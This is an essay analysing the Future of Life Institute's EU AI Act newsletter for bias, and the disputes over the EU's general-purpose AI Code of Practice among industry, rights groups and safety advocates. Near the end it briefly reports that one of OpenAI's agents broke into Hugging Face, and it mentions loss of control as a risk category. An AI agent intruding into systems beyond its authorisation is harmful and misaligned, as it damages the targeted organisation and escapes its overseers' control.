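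Some public summaries were still missing when the AI Office gained the power to issue fines. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, from the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had published a summary for GPT 5.6 Luna but not for GPT 5.6 Sol. The lab acknowledged that OpenAI might not need to publish a separate summary if Sol was built on Luna. According to Wilson Sonsini, the AI Office prefers to begin with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues", so such questions may never reach a formal procedure.

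### Signs of a lean towards strict rules

The newsletter probably leaned a little towards strict rules, most visibly in its headlines. Most titles are plain labels, such as "Scientific Panel Rules", but the few that take a position tend to favour regulation. "Human Rights Are Not Optional" has no quotation marks to mark it as somebody's argument. The subheading of issue 84 states as fact that Trump's plan to deregulate AI "won't protect US companies from global regulation", which is the thesis of a New York Times op-ed by the law professor Anu Bradford.

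Titles that echo critics of regulation are more tentative, as in "Bad for Innovation?" in July 2024 and "Pause the AI Act?" a year later. But Issues 72 and 77 are exceptions to the pattern. The title and subheading of Issue 72 were about a paper on competitiveness by the European Tech Alliance, an industry group. Uuk could have led Issue 77 with the attack on Big Tech, but he called it "AI Office Tender".

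The wording of some summaries suggests the same. In issue 84, the item on OpenAI's letter to California repeatedly makes clear that the views are OpenAI's, with phrases like "the company warns". The item on Bradford also begins with attribution, but ends by stating without it that "Europe must withstand mounting pressure to abandon regulation". It also attributes Europe's lag in AI to weaknesses in its technology sector rather than to digital rules, much as FLI had done since 2023. In issue 77, the summary of the lobbying investigation begins with "According to" but later asserts without attribution that Big Tech has "successfully weaponised the US government".

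This may happen because "she argues" is easy to cut when an essay has to fit into a paragraph. It sometimes favours industry as well. Issue 60 states as fact that businesses such as Roche have difficulty working out how the Act applies to their products.

The choice of items is harder to judge. The newsletter featured industry associations, Hugging Face and the campaign for a pause prominently. My Podcast Data cuts most issues off after the first item or two, which leaves too little to count sources by type. Even a full count would lack a baseline, because nobody outside FLI knows which articles Uuk considered and left out. If campaigners wrote more about the Code than companies did, a fair digest would contain more of their work.

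The newsletter could also favour a strict Code without favouring FLI's version of one. Hugging Face's reviewers and the op-ed echoed in issue 74 called for more attention to discrimination and other present harms, while the four risks that the third draft made compulsory were closer to FLI's traditional concerns. Uuk gave prominent space to critics of those priorities. The newsletters he recommends are similarly mixed, including one by Brakel, his co-author on the 2023 position paper, one by the Center for AI Safety, and one by Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who is sceptical of claims that AI threatens human survival.

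The plainest case of advocacy is issue 78, of 27 May 2025. Uuk devoted both its title, "Cutting Red Tape", and its subheading to an article he had written with Tamkivi in defence of AI safeguards. The subheading disclosed that he was an author. The issue's first item covered a report on two public consultations in which industry had supplied 47.2 percent of the replies and citizens less than 6 percent. But anyone who read only the headline got the editor's own argument, at a time when companies and governments were deciding whether to ask for a pause.

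## Objections to a strict Code and to the institute's role

Technology companies objected that the Code demanded too much of them, while rights and consumer groups objected that the drafts neglected harms people already suffer. FLI's own critics mostly focused instead on its money, its focus on human extinction and its lobbying on the AI Act.

### Industry's objections

The CCIA, which had asked the Commission to "stop the clock", also objected to the final text. In a 10 July statement, *AI Act* (2025), CCIA Europe's policy manager Boniface de Champris called the safety measures "overly prescriptive and disproportionate", giving external evaluations as an example, and argued that parts of the Code went beyond the Act. His main criticism was of the copyright chapter, with its complaints procedure, its requirements for search engines and its vague plans for new opt-outs. In his view, companies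 that signed would be worse off than companies that didn't.

Meta announced on 18 July that it would not sign the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, 2025). Kaplan named none of these measures, so the claim is hard to check.

Other companies were less hostile. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that his company would probably sign, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta warns that EU code could stifle AI innovation*. The Business Software Alliance, a software lobby, found the final text more workable, according to its *BSA Reaction to EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). Twelve European digital associations had called the third draft "encouraging" but insufficient and objected to its reporting duties, according to Agence Europe's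 *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*.

External evaluation is a good example for judging the industry's case, because the CCIA singled it out and FLI had wanted it since 2023. The final Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to testing it themselves. A signatory can skip the outside tests if its model is at least as safe as an existing one with acceptable risks. It can also skip them if it searched early for a suitable evaluator and found none, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty when it assesses the risk.

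This is much milder than the certification FLI had proposed, because the evaluators cannot block a release. The second exception also addresses the shortage of evaluators that Uuk acknowledged in 2026, although a company that would rather avoid outside tests has little reason to search hard for an evaluator. Still, outside testing takes time before a release and gives outsiders access to a valuable product that competitors or spies would like to see.

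In an article the same day, Caroli and Uuk responded to the complaint about burden by arguing that the Code largely matched what leading companies already did. But that doesn't answer the complaint about scope, since companies can voluntarily do things the law doesn't require.

The CCIA's objection on copyright is stronger. The Act requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law but doesn't mention a complaints procedure. The Code adds one, as one of five measures in its copyright chapter, according to EPRS (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. The clause on search engines is less strict than the CCIA suggested, since it only encourages companies to ensure that a website's opt-out from AI training doesn't harm its place in their search index.

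Google and Amazon, both CCIA members, signed within weeks, which fits poorly with the claim that signatories would be at a disadvantage. They may have signed because they expected the AI Office to treat non-signatories with more suspicion, but in that case signing had an advantage. De Champris also complained that the Commission had not yet published its guidelines on who the rules covered. That was true on 10 July, but the Commission published them eight days later, about two weeks before the duties began.

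### The case for a shorter list of risks

Miles Brundage and Dean Ball criticised the first draft more constructively in November 2024. Brundage had been head of policy research at OpenAI, and Ball was a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre in the United States. They wanted the draft to go further in some places and did not argue that it exceeded the Act. They wrote that providers should make public most of what they tell their business customers, and that the vague promise to protect whistleblowers needed details, such as which employees it covered and which authority would receive their reports.

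They objected to the list of systemic risks, where they thought "less is more". Developers already tested whether models could help with cyberattacks and weapons, but nobody knew how to measure a model's effect on "society as a whole" or on "human agency", especially before its release.

They also found the draft unfair to the first company to release a powerful model. It asked for less caution with a new model if similar ones had already proved safe in use, so the first company would have to take full precautions while later ones could do less. Yet those precautions might be the reason the first model caused no harm.

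Brundage and Ball proposed that the Code keep only risks that a developer can observe before release: cyber offence, CBRN weapons, loss of control, autonomous AI research, and persuasion and manipulation. Companies would measure how much a new model adds to the danger from models already available. The drafters would add other risks only if they were extreme, for example comparable to more than $10 billion in damage.

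Four of their five risks are the ones the third draft made compulsory. The five do not include large-scale discrimination, which the first draft had listed and which rights groups fought hardest to keep.

### Remote hazards and present harms

Rights groups objected to the Code's list of systemic risks even before it was shortened. The Center for Democracy and Technology complained in a submission that the first draft favoured "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over documented threats to fundamental rights (CDT, 2024). The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) wanted the Code to name "fundamental rights violations at scale" as a systemic risk.

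The third draft made a category of "additional" risks optional and moved discrimination into it. The optional list also included privacy, freedom of expression, child sexual abuse material, critical infrastructure, the environment and democratic processes. A provider had to consider such a risk only if it was reasonably foreseeable and "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the model, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. On this reasoning, discrimination falls outside the core list because much weaker models discriminate too.

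Laura Lazaro Cabrera of CDT's European office, Laura Caroli and David Evan Harris of the University of California, Berkeley, criticized this logic in a Tech Policy Press op-ed on 28 March 2025. They argued that a harm can become systemic simply because many people use a model. Their example was R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1 appeared to fall below the Act's computing threshold, but the AI Office could still designate it as a systemic-risk model, based partly on its number of users. If DeepSeek then signed the Code, it would not have to address R1's reported problems with bias and disinformation.

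The example is persuasive because the Act would have little reason to count users if only a model's abilities mattered. The three authors also pointed out that the Act's recital on systemic risk comes almost entirely from the Hiroshima code of conduct, a G7 agreement that explicitly mentions harmful bias and discrimination.

They blamed the change on corporate pressure. The best evidence appeared a month later in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, which the newsletter summarised in issue 77. Google and Microsoft had used identical wording in lobby papers to ask for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to become optional, and the third draft included that change.

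This match between a request and a change in the text makes the charge more credible but doesn't prove it. The chairs had their own legal argument, and Brundage and Ball had also proposed a list that left out discrimination. Two companies could use identical wording because they coordinated, as the campaigners concluded, or because both copied it from the same trade association.

Consumer groups raised similar concerns in a friendlier tone. In its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act’s Code of Practice* (2025), the European consumer organisation BEUC thanked the chairs for their openness and for a workshop with civil society on 24 March. BEUC accepted that the Act limited what the Code could do but thought the law left "ample margin" for better consumer protection.

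Hugging Face, writing from the perspective of open and small-scale AI development, welcomed some changes in the third draft but objected that the chairs had enshrined "two of the most problematic categories of systemic risk" while weakening transparency overall. Smaller developers and researchers depend on transparency. A university team that knows what went into a model's training can check the model for bias, but it can do much less to test whether a model might escape human control. Hugging Face also had a business interest in rules that suit open models, and the chairs invited it to the providers' workshops.

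The final Code gave these critics part of what they wanted. Signatories must look for systemic risks of five broad types, one of which is risks to fundamental rights, with discrimination and privacy given as examples. But only the same four risks always count as systemic, so a provider can still examine discrimination, conclude that it is not a systemic risk of its model and go no further.

### Allies with different priorities

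FLI and the rights groups worked together to oppose weakening the AI Act. In late 2023, FLI signed an open letter with the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, Corporate Europe Observatory and others, published as Avaaz's *Human rights in the AI Act*. They asked negotiators to keep compulsory assessments of how high-risk AI affects fundamental rights, and not to accept self-administered voluntary codes as sufficient for general-purpose models. In 2025, FLI defended a voluntary code, though outside experts had written it and a regulator would use it.

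Uuk also helped Corporate Europe Observatory with its 2025 investigation. He told the group that the Commission was trying to be friendly to business but was "disproportionately benefiting Big Tech". Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, similarly complained in June about the access a few American companies had as the drafting ended.

Caroli's two articles show the difference in priorities. The article she wrote with Lazaro Cabrera and Harris is about which harms companies must look for. The one she wrote with Uuk argues that the rules should start on time and doesn't discuss the list of risks. Uuk's 2024 taxonomy includes discrimination and fundamental rights, so FLI must have known about the problem, but its known demands focus on dangerous capabilities and independent testing.

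That focus has a reasonable defence. EU equality law, data protection law and the Act's own rules for high-risk systems already cover many present harms. Far fewer rules require a developer to check whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon. This defence weakened in 2026, when lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules.

### Criticism of the institute

Critics of FLI wrote more about the AI Act, or about the institute in general, than about the Code. An early example is a late-2022 POLITICO profile, which NEWS.am paraphrases. POLITICO reported that FLI, which then had a team of three in Brussels, had influenced some of the most disputed parts of the Act. It also described unease about the institute's backing from Elon Musk and its ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Some people thought the institute drew attention to unlikely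 threats. FLI's Mark Brakel answered with present-day failures, such as aircraft that crashed because pilots could not override an automated system. Zenner, who dealt with the institute as an adviser in Parliament, found its staff pragmatic and knowledgeable but "sometimes a bit too worried about technology".

The size of FLI's funds became known only later. In December 2023, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt wrote in Techdirt's *2023* that Musk had supplied nearly 90 percent of FLI's money. Three months later, POLITICO reported that in May 2021 Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had made a far larger gift of Shiba Inu coins worth $665 million. FLI had started that year with $2.4 million. The blog post *AI apocalypse* (2024) appears to reproduce the POLITICO article.

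On its website, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) calls Vitalik Buterin's gift "unconditional" and says it is partly an endowment that helps guarantee the institute's independence. Nearly half of FLI's spending in 2024 went on grants to other organisations. Buterin has since distanced himself from FLI's politics. According to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety*, he fears that big political campaigns on AI could lead to authoritarian outcomes or a backlash. His public disagreement suggests that he doesn't steer the institute, but the endowment also means that FLI can carry on without persuading its largest donor, or anyone else, that it is right.

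Weiss-Blatt criticised FLI again in December 2024. In Techdirt's *2024*, she accused its president, Max Tegmark, of successfully pushing the EU to bring general-purpose AI into the Act. She presented the law as a warning about what fear of AI does to regulation. She also criticised FLI for seeking stringent rules above 10^25 FLOP, the Act's own threshold. FLI publicly declared in the Bundestag lobby register's *EU-KI-Gesetz* (2024) that it wanted the Act to regulate general-purpose models.

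FLI was a small lobbyist by number of recorded meetings. Schyns (2023), in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*, counted 1,012 meetings on AI that members of the European Parliament had recorded by January 2023. Google led with 28, BEUC had 18 and Microsoft 14, while FLI was not in the top ten. However, most members did not have to report their meetings, and a lobbyist with few meetings can still have more influence than one with many.

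Other critics think talk of extinction helps AI companies. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (November 2023) said the focus on existential risk helped large technology firms by winning them access to politicians and distracting from present harms. CEPS's *The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (January 2024) also argued that such fears held back work on today's problems. CEPS is a Brussels think tank whose corporate members include Google, Meta and Microsoft. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compared the industry with tobacco firms, but said AI companies exaggerate future dangers instead of casting doubt on present ones. He noted that none of the executives who backed the March 2023 call for a moratorium had followed it. FLI organised that call, but Kayser-Bril did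 not name the institute.

The theory that AI companies use talk of extinction to protect themselves from regulation does not fit FLI's advocacy well, because FLI asked for binding outside audits, which Microsoft and Google opposed. The third draft of the Code fits the theory better, because companies still had to assess catastrophic risks, while assessing discrimination became optional. But Google and Microsoft had asked for that change, and there is no evidence that FLI did.

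The criticism continued in 2026, when SpaceWar reported that figures in Silicon Valley and the White House accused FLI of "doomerism" that would slow innovation and help China. The accusation was about FLI's work in general and came while it was running an $8 million advertising campaign in five American states.

### Where the sides really part

The argument over scope is about how much detail a code may add to a general duty. Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, where testers try to make a model misbehave. A recital mentions "internal or independent external testing", but recitals explain a law and don't create duties. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, negotiators in October 2023 were considering regular vetting by independent auditors for the most capable models. The final article does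 not require this.

The industry can therefore fairly argue that the Code brought back a requirement lawmakers had chosen not to impose. Supporters can answer that somebody had to turn a vague duty into practical steps, and that a company may propose different ones. The Code goes further than the Act's text on external evaluation without contradicting it, and Meta's "far beyond" overstates the difference. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* quotes an official assurance that the Code helps with existing obligations "without creating new ones". This is also a little too simple, since signatories take on specific commitments that the Act doesn't spell out.

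The sides disagree about what kind of evidence of risk should count. CDT prioritised harms that have already happened, Brundage and Ball wanted dangers that a company can measure before release, and FLI worries most about disasters that would be too large to learn from afterwards. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, which favours a short list, but it also names fundamental rights among the things such a risk can damage. The evidence has changed since 2024. Cyberattacks by AI agents became harder to dismiss as theoretical after one of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face itself. The incident is a reason to take such hazards seriously, but it doesn't justify giving rights a lower priority, because discrimination by AI models is still just as real.

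Few of FLI's critics addressed its double role as a lobbyist and a publisher of news about the same law. Weiss-Blatt mentioned neither the Code nor the newsletter in her 2024 article, and Corporate Europe Observatory mentioned the newsletter only to introduce Uuk. The objection is still serious. Uuk gave Corporate Europe Observatory a quotation for its investigation of Big Tech, and his newsletter reported the findings two weeks after the group published them. A newspaper journalist quoted in an investigation would normally leave a colleague to report on it.

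The Future of Life Institute does not hide that it publishes *The EU AI Act Newsletter*, but the opening line of issue #101 doesn't mention that the institute lobbies on the law. The page for the audio edition, by Uuk, is more open about the lobbying.

Readers can check the newsletter's dates and quotations, which are mostly reliable, against the originals, but disclosure doesn't reveal what Uuk left out. The newsletter is therefore a good way to find out what happened to the Act, but anyone judging the strength of the case against a strict Code should also read the Code's critics directly.
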